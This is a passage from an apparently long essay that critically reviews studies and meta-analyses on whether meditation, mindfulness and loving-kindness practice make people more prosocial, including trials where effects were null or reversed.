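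The average effect on empathy was r = 0.44, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.84, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The estimates for connectedness (0.22), aggression (0.11) and prejudice (0.11) all had intervals that included zero. For aggression, where a positive number means less aggression, the interval ran from −0.17 to 0.48.

Berry and colleagues avoided the problem of self-compassion by looking only at how people behaved towards others. They found that mindfulness training reliably increased compassionate helping, which relieves someone's distress, and reduced prejudice and retaliation. They found no reliable effect on instrumental helping, such as helping someone complete a task, or on generous helping, such as sharing money, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of help that usually requires the helper to give up the most.

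Valor and colleagues found similar results in three experiments. In all three, loving-kindness meditation made people feel more love than a breathing exercise did, but its effects on donations to strangers were mixed. When the researchers pooled these experiments with seven earlier studies, the result depended on participants' age and the measure of kindness. They suggest that the meditation can lead young people to donate, but that warm feelings may not be enough to make older adults share what they have.

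### Does the effect disappear with an active control?

In their abstract, Kreplin and colleagues report that compassion increased only when the control group was passive, and only when the meditation teacher was a co-author of the study. If this were true, it would suggest that meditation makes people no more compassionate than watching a nature video does, and that the apparent benefit comes from the researchers' enthusiasm.

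The numbers in the review don't support such a strong conclusion. The average effect on compassion was r = 0.37 in trials with active controls and r = 0.36 in trials with passive ones. The estimate for active controls was much less precise, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.78, so it narrowly missed statistical significance while the other one reached it. (The interval for passive controls appears as 0.20 to 0.79, but the upper end is probably a misprint, since the estimate should lie near the middle.)

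To show that the type of control matters, researchers have to test the difference between the two averages. One average can be statistically significant and the other not, even when they are equal. For example, if two polls each find 54% support for a new law, one from 2,000 people and the other from 100, only the larger poll is good evidence of a majority, although both found the same level of support. Kreplin and colleagues tested the difference and got a test statistic of 0.006, where a significant difference would require about 3.84.

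Kreplin and colleagues interpret the wide interval as a sign that some trials with active controls found no change in compassion, or a reduction. But an interval around an average doesn't show what the individual trials found. In their list of trials, only three of the pooled compassion trials had an active control, and all three found an improvement. The interval is wide because there were so few of them. A 2013 experiment by Weng and colleagues would have been a fourth, but Kreplin and colleagues cite it only in their introduction and don't include it among the 22 trials.

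The finding about teachers is a little stronger. The average effect was 0.42 when a co-author taught the meditation and 0.26 when someone else did or when participants used recordings or written instructions. This difference was not significant either (2.65 against the same threshold of 3.84), but it is large enough to take seriously. However, the two comparisons divide the trials in almost the same way. Only two of the pooled compassion trials had no teacher from the research team, and both had active controls, while five of the other six used waiting lists. Even if the difference were real, nobody could tell whether the teacher or the control group was responsible.

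Berry and colleagues describe the headline finding more broadly, as one about prosociality in general. But across all outcomes, Kreplin and colleagues found an average of r = 0.27 with active controls and 0.25 with passive ones, both significant. Luberto and colleagues also found small to medium effects against active controls, and Valor and colleagues pooled only comparisons with active controls. So the effect probably holds up against an active control, but there are still too few actively controlled trials that measure kindness to other people over more than a few minutes.

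### Missing trials

Suppose the true effect of a meditation course on generosity is d = 0.3, and many teams test it with 20 people in each group. In a trial that small, the observed effect has to reach about 0.64 to be significant, which will happen roughly one time in seven. If journals publish only the significant results, a form of publication bias, every published trial will report an effect more than twice as large as the real one. A reviewer who averages these trials will also get an inflated estimate, with a narrow confidence interval that makes it look more reliable than it is.

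The early experiments look a bit like what we would see if only statistically significant results were published. The 2013 result on redistribution (d = 0.65) was only just significant, and the crutches results would not have been significant if one or two people had behaved differently. This is a reason to expect larger trials to find smaller effects, though it doesn't show that there are unpublished failures.

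Researchers can also select results within a trial. Kreplin and colleagues found that 48% of the studies they reviewed reported "marginally significant" results, with p-values from 0.06 to 0.14, mostly without particular caution. In one paper, the researchers called a difference in favour of meditation marginally significant at p = 0.069, but on the next page they called a comparison that did not favour meditation non-significant at the same p-value.

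To estimate how serious publication bias might be, Kreplin and colleagues calculated that 396 unpublished studies with null results would be needed to make their overall average non-significant. This assumes that the missing studies average out at zero. If some of them found that meditation made people less kind, fewer would be enough. The calculation also doesn't show how much the missing studies would shrink the effect, which is a more realistic worry than the effect vanishing.

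Berry and colleagues searched for dissertations and preprints as well as journal articles, and registered their hypothesis and analysis plan before analysing the data. They conclude that their findings were "not wholly dependent on selective reporting". This is reasonable evidence that mindfulness training has some effect on behaviour, but the true average effect could still be well below 0.43.

### Expectations and teachers

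People who have spent eight weeks learning to wish others well can easily guess what a questionnaire about kindness is for. Such demand characteristics are especially hard to remove from compassion training, because the training tells people to be compassionate. Berry and colleagues mention an experiment in which exposing people to the language of loving-kindness, without the meditation, made them more sensitive to the imagined pain of others.

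Hiding the measurement makes a study of kindness much more convincing, because someone in a waiting area who doesn't know the test has begun has no obvious reason to perform for the experimenter. The crutches experiments therefore deserve more weight than most studies of their size, and self-reports deserve less. In *Spreading positive change*, Engert, Klimecki and Kanske (2023), who are otherwise enthusiastic about meditation, point to evidence that self-reported kindness rises whatever kind of meditation people practise.

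But hiding the measurement doesn't equalise what people expect from the training. Someone who has long heard that meditation makes people calm and kind may start to see herself that way once she takes it up, but a few weeks of brain-training games are unlikely to have this effect. Kreplin and colleagues describe a study in which people given brief mindfulness training had much higher expectations than a control group, even though nobody had told them they were meditating.

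A psychologist named Smith found a way around this in the 1970s. He invented a fake meditation technique, which consisted of sitting in a dark room for 20 minutes twice a day and thinking about anything at all. He wrote a 71-page manual about its benefits and gave it to an assistant, who lectured participants on them without knowing that the technique was fake. Kreplin and colleagues recommend controls of this kind but acknowledge that they may introduce other problems.

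A teacher's beliefs can also affect the results. Earlier researchers had reported that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. When another team repeated the experiment with experimenters who didn't know what to expect, they found no effect. The effect appeared only when the team led the experimenters to expect it. A meditation teacher who helped design a trial knows what the researchers hope to find, and she spends weeks with one group and often no time with the other. She might also be a better teacher than someone the researchers had hired. In that case her students could really become kinder, but people who took the same programme with a different teacher would benefit less.

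In the review by Kreplin and colleagues, single sessions had an average effect of r = 0.28 and longer programmes had an average of 0.25. If meditation slowly changed how people see others, longer programmes should have larger effects. The programmes differed in what they taught and measured, so this isn't a clean comparison. But a five-minute exercise is unlikely to transform anyone's view of the self. Such quick results seem better explained by a brief change in mood or attention, or by participants guessing what the researchers wanted.

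The same issue affects the main result from Berry and colleagues, who found that single-session exercises had reliable effects on behaviour measured immediately afterwards. This is useful evidence about how people act a few minutes after meditating, but it provides little evidence about whether they would still be kinder the following month.

### Why the reviewers disagree

Two teams graded much the same trials very differently. Kreplin and colleagues rated most of their trials weak and none strong, while Luberto and colleagues, who searched for trials less than a year later, judged that many had a low risk of bias. The grades differed partly because Kreplin's team used strict criteria. A strong trial had to meet six of seven, which included having an active control, using a teacher who was not an author, and dealing with demand characteristics. Hardly any meditation research from that period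 did all of this. Grading also involves judgement, and Kreplin's three graders initially agreed on 72% of the grades.

The teams also chose different trials. Contemplative traditions teach mindfulness together with ethics, but many modern courses leave the ethics out, and reviewers disagree about which version to study. When a course also teaches kindness, it is harder to know whether the meditation or the moral instruction had the effect. To address this, a meta-analysis by Donald and colleagues (2019) compared courses with and without ethical teaching. It also compared self-reports with observed behaviour, and found no difference in either comparison.

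Berry and colleagues object that Donald's team didn't isolate the trials that matter most, those that taught mindfulness without ethics and measured observed behaviour. The group of courses without ethical teaching included self-reports, and the group of observed outcomes included courses that taught ethics. Donald's team also included studies that compared existing meditators with other people, who may have differed from the start. Berry's team therefore kept only randomised trials that met both conditions. They still found an effect, which is probably the best evidence in any of these reviews that the benefit doesn't come entirely from telling people to be kind.

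The remaining disagreement is largely about how much to infer from weak trials with mostly consistent results. Engert and colleagues treat the meta-analyses as confirmation that meditation makes people more prosocial, and suggest that the benefits could spread through social networks. Kreplin and colleagues consider it premature to call such results "encouraging". The sceptics seem right that the size of the effect is still very uncertain, but the results from hidden observation and active controls make it unlikely that there is no effect.

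Meditation apps could settle some of this cheaply, because they can give thousands of people identical instructions without a charismatic teacher, but researchers have so far mostly used them to study other outcomes. *Mindfulness on the Palm of Your Hand* (2026), a review of mindfulness apps for adults without clinical conditions, includes 23 randomised trials, of which two measured compassion and none measured aggression.

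## When does meditation leave people no kinder, or less kind?

Even if meditation makes people kinder by 0.3 standard deviations on average, most small trials will miss the benefit, so a null result from one of them is weak evidence that meditation doesn't work. A significant result in the wrong direction is more surprising, because with 40 people in each group it would occur in fewer than one in a thousand trials if the true effect on that outcome were 0.3. Researchers have found several such results. Some are fragile, but they also suggest reasons why calm attention might sometimes make people less helpful.

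### Two trials with little change

In a 2022 trial, Kaplan and colleagues randomly assigned 204 healthy adults to eight weeks of mindfulness training, compassion training or a health education discussion group. Participants filled in questionnaires and completed a stressful laboratory task. They also wore a recorder that sampled sound from their daily lives, and research assistants coded their behavior from the recordings. Behavior recorded this way is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, since few people can keep up a performance during an everyday argument.

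Neither kind of meditation reliably changed how people felt, how their bodies responded to stress, or what the recorder picked up. The results didn't clearly differ for people who were more distressed at the start or more engaged with the training. The researchers had no obvious motive for finding this, since Kaplan is a certified instructor in a trademarked compassion programme and two of her co-authors help run the Emory University centre that owns the trademark.

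With about 68 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations less than half the time, although the team describes the trial as large enough to detect all but small effects. So the trial is good evidence against a large change in everyday behaviour, but is consistent with the modest average effect in the meta-analyses.

*Is the Mind More Powerful Than the Heart* is an account of a preregistered trial that measured both self-reports and behaviour. In *Is the Mind More Powerful Than the Heart*, 58 people practised loving-kindness meditation, 53 reflected on the ideas behind it without meditating, and 92 stayed on a waiting list. The main results, compared with the waiting list, were:

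| Outcome | Loving-kindness meditation | Loving-kindness reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | Improved | No clear change |
| Self-reported compassion | Improved | Improved |
| Willingness to help | No clear change | Improved |
| Aggressive behaviour | No clear change | Improved |
| Donations to charity | No clear change | No clear change |

The meditators felt better and described themselves as more compassionate, but they didn't give more to charity. People who only thought about loving-kindness improved on more measures. These results don't compare the two groups directly, so they don't show that thinking works better than meditating. The researchers also measured about ten outcomes in two groups, so they should expect around one false positive. Still, if meditation itself caused the benefits, it would be odd for the group that didn't meditate to do at least as well.

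### Less guilt, fewer amends

Tom forgets his sister's fortieth birthday and feels awful. The guilt is unpleasant, but it makes him want to ring her and apologise. A mindfulness recording would tell him to notice the feeling without judging it and bring his attention back to his breath. If this eases guilt the way it eases worry about the dentist, Tom will feel better but may never call her.

Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal tested this idea in eight experiments with more than 1,400 people, which they report in *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2021). In the first, described in the Foster School of Business's *Got Guilt*, people wrote about either the previous day or something that had made them feel guilty. They then listened to recorded instructions either to focus on their breathing or to let their minds wander. Those who focused on their breathing felt less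 guilty, whichever topic they had written about.

In another experiment, participants wrote about a time they had wronged someone, and some then meditated. They all divided an imaginary $100 between a birthday present for that person, a charity for African flood victims, and themselves. The meditators allocated about 17% less to the present than the others did, and their lower guilt statistically accounted for the difference.

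The money was imaginary, and people who spent less on the present weren't necessarily less kind overall, since they could give some of the rest to flood victims. Guilt can also distort generosity. Psychologists have found that people who feel guilty sometimes compensate their victim at the expense of others who weren't involved. But someone who has hurt a friend usually owes that friend something, and donating to strangers doesn't repair the friendship.

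Hafenbrack also co-wrote a 2020 paper, *Helping People by Being in the Present*, which found that mindfulness increased prosocial behaviour. The two findings are compatible if people help for different reasons. A person who helps because she has noticed a colleague struggling may help more when she is calm and attentive, but one who helps because she feels bad about herself has less reason to do so once that feeling fades.

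In the last experiment, people who had wronged someone listened to either a loving-kindness recording or a breathing one. The loving-kindness group reported stronger intentions to contact the person, apologise and make up. They also felt more love and focused more on others. This fits the idea that the content of the practice matters. However, the breathing exercise had reduced amends in the earlier experiments, so loving-kindness may only have avoided that effect.

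Insight into no-self is very different from a breathing exercise, but it could lead to a similar problem. A meditator who learns to see guilt as a passing event that belongs to no one may find it easier to ignore. She would then need some other reason to care about the person she had hurt.

### Money instead of cleaner air

*Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes* (Le Houcq Corbi, Koch and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with results opposite to those the researchers had predicted. They had preregistered the hypotheses that mindfulness would make people greener and more generous. For 31 days, 42 young adults in Munich did a daily 15-minute online mindfulness session, while another 40 followed a course on topics such as sleep, diet and stress.

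Before and after the training, participants made 100 choices between helping the environment and taking money. One option might give them €5 and cut carbon dioxide emissions slightly or not at all, while the other would cut emissions more but pay nothing. The researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out, buying and destroying European emissions certificates if it included an emissions cut.

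Before the training, participants chose the greener option 42% of the time. Afterwards, the mindfulness group chose it less often, while the control group hardly changed. Compared with the control training, the mindfulness training roughly halved the odds of a green choice (β = −0.68 in log odds, p = 0.019). The researchers' hopes are unlikely to explain this result, because they were hoping for the opposite.

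The evidence that the training made people less generous to each other is much weaker. In a separate task, participants could either keep €5 to €10 for themselves or split €10 equally with another person. The training had no detectable effect on what they chose (p > 0.94). It seemed to make them slower to choose the generous option relative to the selfish one, but this just missed significance (p = 0.057). A model that combined choices with decision times suggested that, after the training, they leaned slightly towards the selfish option before weighing the details.

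That model was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it in advance. Le Houcq Corbi and colleagues describe the result as a reduced preference for prosocial outcomes, but recipients got as much money as before. Donations to environmental organisations and attitudes towards the environment didn't change either. One surprising result among several tasks could still be due to chance.

The team suggests that mindfulness may have made people feel less guilty about taking the money. This would fit the experiments on making amends, but nobody measured guilt in the Munich trial. The team also points out that most of the exercises focused on the participant's own breath, body and thoughts, and only a few sessions were on loving-kindness.

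### Do people become more like themselves?

Another possibility is that mindfulness makes people act more on whatever they already value. It could then make a devoted volunteer more helpful and an ambitious loner less helpful. Michael Poulin and colleagues tested a version of this in *Minding Your Own Business* (2021). They distinguished people who see themselves as independent, and think mainly of their own traits ("I am smart"), from people who see themselves as interdependent, and think of their relationships and groups ("I am a sister").

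In the first experiment, 366 students at the University at Buffalo listened to a 15-minute recording. Half focused on their breathing and half let their minds wander. The researchers described both exercises as meditation, so the two groups should have had similar expectations. The students then read about a charity for poor people in rural areas and could stay to stuff envelopes for its fundraising appeal. *When “Om” Sounds Like “I’m”*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that mindfulness led the more interdependent students to stuff 17% more envelopes and the more independent ones to stuff 15% fewer.

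The exercise had no detectable effect on how compassionate students said they felt towards the people in the article. This is evidence against the idea that mindfulness works by increasing compassion, and it fits Poulin's view that mindfulness "on its own is not prosocial—or antisocial".

The second experiment, with 325 students online, tried to change how people saw themselves. Before doing one of the two exercises, students clicked on the pronouns in a story that used either "I" or "we". Mindfulness raised the odds of volunteering to contact donors by 40% among those who had read "we" and lowered them among those who had read "I". The Association for Psychological Science gives the drop as 33%, but the odds ratio that Poulin and colleagues report, 0.77, corresponds to 23%.

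The statistics in both experiments make the results look more certain than they are. For the envelopes, the researchers used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their average. If students stuffed 20 envelopes on average, nearly everyone would stuff between 10 and 30 under this model. But 16% stuffed none, and the highest count was 158. When counts vary this much, a Poisson model can easily make a chance difference look real.

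In the online experiment, only about 30% of students volunteered, and there were around 80 students in each combination of story and exercise. The reported changes in odds amount to roughly six extra volunteers in one group and four fewer in another, which could easily happen by chance. The researchers got a very small p-value from a method that treated the spring and summer terms as two clusters of students, but that method needs many more clusters to be reliable.

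In *Trait Mindfulness and Prosocial Behavior*, Poulin, Ministero and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern in a third group of students. They measured how mindful the 149 students were in everyday life and gave them the same kind of envelope task. More mindful students stuffed more envelopes if they identified strongly with groups or scored low on individualism. But the researchers did not assign anyone to meditate, did not preregister the study, and tried several measures of how the students saw themselves. An independent team still needs to repeat the original experiments with a larger sample.

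If amplification is real, the average effect of meditation will depend on who takes part. A trial could show a benefit if most participants already feel responsible for others, while the same course could have no effect, or do some harm, at a company that attracts strong individualists. Amplification is close to the helper claim, but it adds the risk that an agent with other priorities might pursue those more effectively.

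### Better than the average meditator

Meditation could inflate the ego, although many people expect the opposite. When people practise something, it often becomes important to how they see themselves, and they then tend to overrate themselves at it. A keen cook, for example, may decide that she cooks better than most of her friends. Psychologists call this the self-centrality principle, and it could also apply to humility or freedom from envy.

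Scientific American's *The Science of Spiritual Narcissism* describes how Jochen Gebauer and colleagues tested the principle in 2018. They followed 93 yoga students for up to 15 weeks and compared their answers just after a class with their answers when they hadn't done yoga for at least a day. After class, the students had higher self-esteem, were more likely to rate themselves above the average student in their class, and scored higher on communal narcissism, the belief that one is exceptionally good at helping others. The questionnaire for it included the statement "I will be well known for the good deeds I will have done."

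The team then followed 162 meditators for up to four weeks, again comparing answers given after practice with those given without it. The practices included loving-kindness meditation. After meditating, people attached more importance to qualities such as being free from envy, and were more inclined to say that they had more of these qualities than the average participant. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Meditation quiets the ego* (Bownds, 2018), the greater importance statistically accounted for the higher self-ratings, which in turn accounted for some of the improvement in well-being.

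In *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement* (2021), Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues repeated both experiments in Canada with preregistered plans. They again found more self-enhancement, this time with 97 yoga students and 300 university students in a meditation programme. They didn't clearly replicate the proposed mechanism, that the practice first becomes more central to how people see themselves. When they pooled their data with Gebauer's, the results supported the mechanism too, but this isn't an independent confirmation because the pooled data include the original experiments. Differences in measurement and sampling may explain why the new data alone were less clear.

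The main finding is therefore better supported than most of the others here. But some of what was measured as self-enhancement could be accurate self-assessment. A person who has just spent twenty minutes wishing her rivals well may really be less envious than usual, and than the average participant at that moment. This explains the higher scores on communal narcissism less convincingly.

These experiments also didn't measure how participants treated anyone, so they don't show that feeling superior made people less kind. Higher self-esteem might even make some people more patient. But the finding does undermine self-reported kindness as evidence that meditation works. If meditators come to value being caring, and then overrate how caring they are, their questionnaire scores will rise even if they treat people exactly as before. This could happen without anyone trying to please the researchers,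 because the meditators would sincerely believe their answers.

People who claim special insight may be especially prone to this. Scientific American also describes research by Roos Vonk and Anouk Visser on "spiritual superiority", which they measured with items such as "I am aware of things that others are not aware of". Scores correlated with communal narcissism and were higher among people from centres that teach skills such as aura reading than among mindfulness trainees. The research was correlational, so these centres may attract people who already think they are special.

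### How fair are these tests?

Several of the adverse results came after people listened to a single meditation recording. Few Buddhist teachers would expect 15 minutes of breathing exercises to make a student compassionate. They could reasonably say that these experiments tested relaxation more than contemplative training. Some researchers have found benefits with more practice. In *Mindfulness and media-driven prosociality*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed news photographs of war to people in China. Short mindfulness training made the victims seem less distant to participants, while longer training increased help that takes money or time, such as donating and volunteering, though not necessarily empathy.

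Du, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness training reduces slippery slope effects in moral decision-making and moral judgment*, compared 32 people who took an eight-week course with 26 on a waiting list. The training reduced slippery slope effects, in which small wrongs make larger ones easier to commit or accept. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and had a passive control.

But a low dose can't explain all of these results, since the Munich training lasted a month and Kaplan's participants trained for eight weeks. Le Houcq Corbi and colleagues considered whether a medium amount of practice might make people less prosocial before a larger amount makes them more so, but found no support for this in earlier research. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Prosocial Intentions Are More Affected by Mindfulness*, also mention an eight-week programme that made people less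 willing to help when helping required little of them.

Another reply is that these exercises left out the ethics. Hafenbrack told PsyPost (*Mindfulness meditation reduces prosocial reparative behaviors*, 2022) that many modern programmes have "massively toned down or completely removed" the ideas that encouraged people to treat others well. *The Role of One's Motive in Meditation Practices and Prosociality* similarly argues that meditation techniques belong with moral teaching and a particular way of life, and may have bad consequences without them.

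Xiao and colleagues tested mindfulness exercises with 134 Chinese pupils aged about 13 to 15. One group did a 25-minute mindfulness exercise, another did a version that included ethical ideas such as "all beings are equal", and a third relaxed. The pupils then said how much of an imaginary 100 yuan they would give to poor students. On average, the relaxation group offered 79, the ordinary mindfulness group 81, and the group that heard the ethical version 64. Among 101 university students, neither mindfulness exercise made a difference.

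The researchers assigned three whole school classes, one to each exercise, so an existing difference between the classes, rather than the ethical teaching, could have made the teenagers stingier. The evidence on short ethical exercises is also mixed. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Chen and Jordan in which adding ethical ideas to a short mindfulness programme made people more likely to donate.

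If meditators become kinder only when they are also taught ethics, then mindfulness, at least, isn't enough on its own to make people kinder. A meditator who must first learn that other people matter doesn't get her concern for them from mindfulness alone. Traditional teachers could accept this, since many of them teach ethics first.

The choice of outcomes probably matters too. Berry and colleagues found the most reliable benefits for helping someone in distress, but participants in the experiments with adverse results never faced a suffering person. Students stuffed envelopes, divided imaginary money or chose between euros and carbon certificates. Someone who gives up her chair for a woman on crutches may still take €5 instead of preventing a few kilograms of emissions. The Munich result is therefore a poor test of compassion in person, but it is still relevant because carbon emissions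 mostly harm people the emitter will never meet.

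## Is it insight or the practice of caring that changes behaviour?

Most meditation courses combine several kinds of training, so when people who take them become kinder, it's hard to tell why. An ideal experiment would randomly assign people to one of four courses. The insight course would teach them to see thoughts and feelings as passing events that nobody owns, and the care course would have them practise goodwill. A third would combine the two, and a fourth would teach something unrelated. If insight makes ordinary volunteers kinder, they should end up kinder after the insight course than after the unrelated one, and kinder after the combined course than after the care course. If only the practice of caring matters, insight training should make no difference in either comparison.

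The three most relevant trials each include only part of this design, and the researchers don't agree on which ideas count as insight.

### Three months of practising care

The ReSource Project is the best known of the three. It divided contemplative training into 13-week modules, each with a three-day retreat, a weekly two-hour class and daily home practice.

| Module | Main exercises | Intended skills |
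|---|---|---|
| Presence | Following the breath, and moving attention through the body | Attention and awareness of the body |
| Affect | Loving-kindness meditation, and telling a partner about a difficult moment and something to be grateful for | Care, gratitude and acceptance of difficult emotions |
| Perspective | Watching and labelling thoughts, and retelling an event to a partner from the viewpoint of one "inner part" | Observing one's own thinking and taking other viewpoints |

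Two groups of about 80 people took all three modules over nine months. Both began with Presence. One group then took Affect followed by Perspective, and the other took them in the opposite order. Another 81 people took only Affect, and 90 people took the tests without any training.

After each module, participants played games for real money, decided how much of €50 to donate to charities, and chose whether to help another player through a maze. They also answered hypothetical questions about sharing money. Böckler and colleagues combined these measures into a score for altruistic behaviour.

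Scores rose more during Affect than in the untrained group, by d = 0.30. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.55, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to moderate. Neither Presence nor Perspective had a detectable effect. The amount people would pay to punish unfair players fell in every group during the study, and no module affected it.

This is better evidence than most trials of meditation provide. Only 8% of participants dropped out, the teachers didn't collect or analyse the data, and participants made most of their choices anonymously on a computer. However, the researchers didn't assign people to groups by simple randomisation. They recruited people in two waves about a year apart and balanced the groups on traits such as age, income and empathy. Two thirds of the untrained people joined in the second wave, when the nine-month programme was no longer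 on offer. Altruism scores were similar across the groups at the start, which makes this less worrying.

Unlike the untrained group, people in Affect also had a teacher, classmates and retreats. These probably don't explain the whole benefit of Affect, because people in the other modules had them too and didn't become clearly more generous. Another explanation is harder to rule out: after practising compassion for three months, people may have acted generously because they knew what the researchers hoped to see. Böckler and colleagues argue that their design controls for this because the untrained group took the same tests, but nobody had been encouraging that group to be compassionate.

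### Did Affect do better than Perspective?

Trautwein (2019) explains that to attribute a benefit to a specific practice, researchers need to compare that practice with others taught in an equivalent setting, by equivalent teachers and with the same amount of training. In the ReSource Project, this means comparing the modules with each other. The main article instead compares each module with the untrained group, and the comparisons between modules appear in a supplement.

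The researchers could detect a benefit over no training for Affect but not for Perspective, even if the two modules had similar effects. Suppose Affect increases altruistic behaviour by 0.3 standard deviations and Perspective by 0.2. With about 150 people taking Perspective and 85 untrained people, the researchers would miss the benefit of Perspective about seven times in ten. So the result is good evidence that practising care makes people somewhat more generous than no training does, but much weaker evidence that Perspective does nothing.

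One of Perspective's exercises comes fairly close to training in contemplative insight, because participants observed their thoughts and learned to treat them as mental events instead of accurate pictures of reality. In the partner exercise, however, a participant might describe a job interview from the viewpoint of her "inner clown" while her partner tried to work out which part of her was speaking. The model behind this exercise treats inner parts as stable patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour. A Buddhist teacher who wants students to stop believing in a lasting self would presumably not want them to believe in lasting inner parts instead.

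The module is a better test of whether practice at understanding other minds makes people more generous. The listener in the partner exercise had to work out how the speaker saw things, and participants also practised taking the viewpoint of people very unlike themselves. The module had no clear effect on generosity, which isn't very surprising, since the same skill helps a negotiator pursue their own interests.

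The order of the modules also allows a rough test of the helper claim. If learning to observe one's thoughts removes obstacles to caring, people who took Perspective before Affect should have gained more from Affect than people who took only Affect. Böckler and colleagues found no such difference, but with about 80 people in each group, they would have missed a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time.

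Judged by questionnaires alone, the training would have looked much more successful. Compared with the untrained group, people described themselves as more caring and helpful after Presence (d = 0.27), Affect (0.40) and Perspective (0.36). The gain grew from 0.23 after three months to 0.64 after nine. But changes in how people described themselves were unrelated to changes in their altruistic behaviour.

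### Adding insight to care

The best evidence in favour of insight comes from Furnell and colleagues, whose two mindfulness courses at a British university in China differed only in the last three weeks. They randomly assigned 21 students to spend those weeks on more ethics-based practice and 20 to spend them on impermanence, attachment and interdependence.

During the last three weeks, both groups could sign online petitions for environmental and social causes as optional homework. The students who had studied insight signed more, averaging 2.20 on a five-step scale from "0" to "6+", while the ethics group averaged 0.95. The two groups had scored almost the same on a similar task before their courses diverged, and the later difference was statistically significant after adjusting for those scores (p = 0.003).

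The gap is about one standard deviation, which is at least twice the average effect of meditation on kindness in the main meta-analyses. Three weeks of extra lessons are unlikely to have had such a large effect, so the true benefit, if there is one, is probably smaller. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the students reported their own totals. Someone who has just contemplated how all living things depend on each other might find an environmental petition especially appealing without being any more willing to help a friend move house.

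In the second test, each student could keep a ticket in a raffle for 1,000 yuan or donate it to the World Food Programme. Fourteen of 18 students in the insight group donated, compared with 12 of 20 in the ethics group. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the result doesn't rule out an effect of insight on donations. The true gap could be anything from about 10 percentage points in favour of the ethics group to nearly 50 in favour of the insight group.

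The questionnaire results support the case for insight less than they appear to. During the course, self-reported kindness rose in the insight group and fell in the ethics group. But nearly all of the fall happened in weeks three to five, when both groups were having the same lessons, so something other than the course content, such as chance or class atmosphere, must have made the groups diverge then. After Furnell and colleagues adjusted for scores at week five, the difference that arose in the final three weeks was not significant (p = 0.10).

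In the final weeks, feelings of connection to other people rose in the insight group and fell in the ethics group. Within the insight group, students who came to feel more connected also tended to increase their volunteering (r = 0.49). The researchers suggest that connectedness explains why the insight lessons worked. They also report a link between connectedness and self-reported kindness in the ethics group, but the correlation of 0.79 and the p-value of 0.59 can't both be right, because a correlation that strong among 21 people would be highly significant.

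Furnell taught both courses. Students rated his teaching about equally in each, which suggests he prepared similarly for both, but he could still have conveyed different hopes to the two groups. The team measured many outcomes and didn't preregister the study.

If the result holds up, it supports the helper claim more than the sufficiency claim, which says that insight alone is enough for kindness. The students who contemplated impermanence had already spent three weeks on ethics, including practices meant to cultivate care. The study therefore compares care plus insight with more care, and no group learned insight alone.

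### Impermanence without kindness

Chen and Jordan (2018), in *Incorporating Ethics Into Brief Mindfulness Practice*, came closer to including such a group. Their experiment was much larger, with 621 undergraduates, but the training was much weaker, consisting of a ten-minute recording on each of six days. One group did secular mindfulness exercises, another did an ethical version, and a control group analysed poems. They described all three activities to students as mindfulness, so that the groups would expect similar benefits.

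The secular version taught some of what Buddhists count as insight. Students learned to notice that bodily tension, emotions and thoughts come and go. On the last day, they heard that there was "no point in reacting to something that is so temporary". In the ethical version, students reflected that all living beings breathe the same air and want to be happy. They also silently wished happiness to everyone, and heard that other beings' suffering is "just as important as my own".

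Afterwards, everyone received 15 Canadian dollars and read about Gaby, a widow struggling to find decent housing for herself and her three-year-old son. They could give any of the money to a charity that wanted to build her a home.

| Exercise | Gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical mindfulness | 60.5% | $6.34 |
| Secular mindfulness | 49.7% | $4.87 |
| Analysing poems | 57.4% | $5.57 |

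The ethical group gave more than the secular group (d = 0.24, p = 0.020), but neither differed significantly from the students who had analysed poems. About half the gap between the two mindfulness groups came from low donations in the secular group. So the experiment is evidence that the content of mindfulness training matters, but it doesn't show that the ethical version made students more generous than they would have been without it.

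The results also depended on how empathic the students were before the training. Among the less empathic students, those who did the secular exercises gave less than those who analysed poems. Among the more empathic students, those who did the ethical exercises gave more than those who analysed poems. This fits the idea from *Minding Your Own Business* that mindfulness strengthens whatever tendencies people already have.

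The less empathic students provide the best test between the sufficiency and helper claims. They had the most room to gain if noticing impermanence could create concern, but they gave less. This is weak evidence against the sufficiency claim, because the p-value was 0.047, students with below-average empathy are still far from indifferent to other people, and an hour of recordings is unlikely to give anyone much insight.

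Furnell and colleagues classify interdependence as wisdom, so they cite this experiment as a sign that insight matters. Chen and Jordan classify interdependence as ethics and acknowledge that their recordings may have encouraged compassion directly, as loving-kindness meditation does.

Both teams have a point, because "interdependence" can mean two things. As a factual claim, it means people's lives depend on each other. A factory owner who realises how much she depends on her workers might treat them better, or she might make sure they can't strike. When contemplative teachers present the idea, they usually also suggest that other people's welfare matters as much as one's own. Śāntideva needed a long argument to get from no-self to that conclusion, but students in the ethical group simply heard it on the third day. If they became more generous as a result, this shows moral teaching can work,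 but not whether insight would have led them to the same conclusion.

### Expecting to become someone else

Other researchers have tried to change how people see themselves without meditation. In one experiment in *Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013), 155 adults considered how much they would change over the next year. Half judged how easily they could think of ten reasons why their identity would stay the same, which is hard enough to raise doubts, and then read about research suggesting that people's characters change. The other half considered only two reasons and read that characters are stable.

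Everyone then had a one in four chance of winning $6 and decided in advance how much of it to give to Save the Children. People who expected to change gave considerably more than people who expected to stay the same when the money was due in a year (d ≈ 0.85), but there was no difference when it was due in a week.

This is roughly what we would expect if Parfit's reaction to reductionism were common. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who felt less connected to their future selves also gave away more of the money they were due in a year, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.26). But participants who expected to change didn't become more generous with money they would receive soon. Someone who thinks she will be a different person next year may feel that a bonus due then will go to somebody else anyway, so donating it doesn't feel like much of a sacrifice.

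Bartels and colleagues also mention earlier research in which the same kind of exercise made people more eager to take money now rather than wait for a larger amount. These people seem to have cared less about their future selves but no less about their present ones. A Buddhist teacher would hope for a different result, since no-self applies equally to the person who wants the money today.

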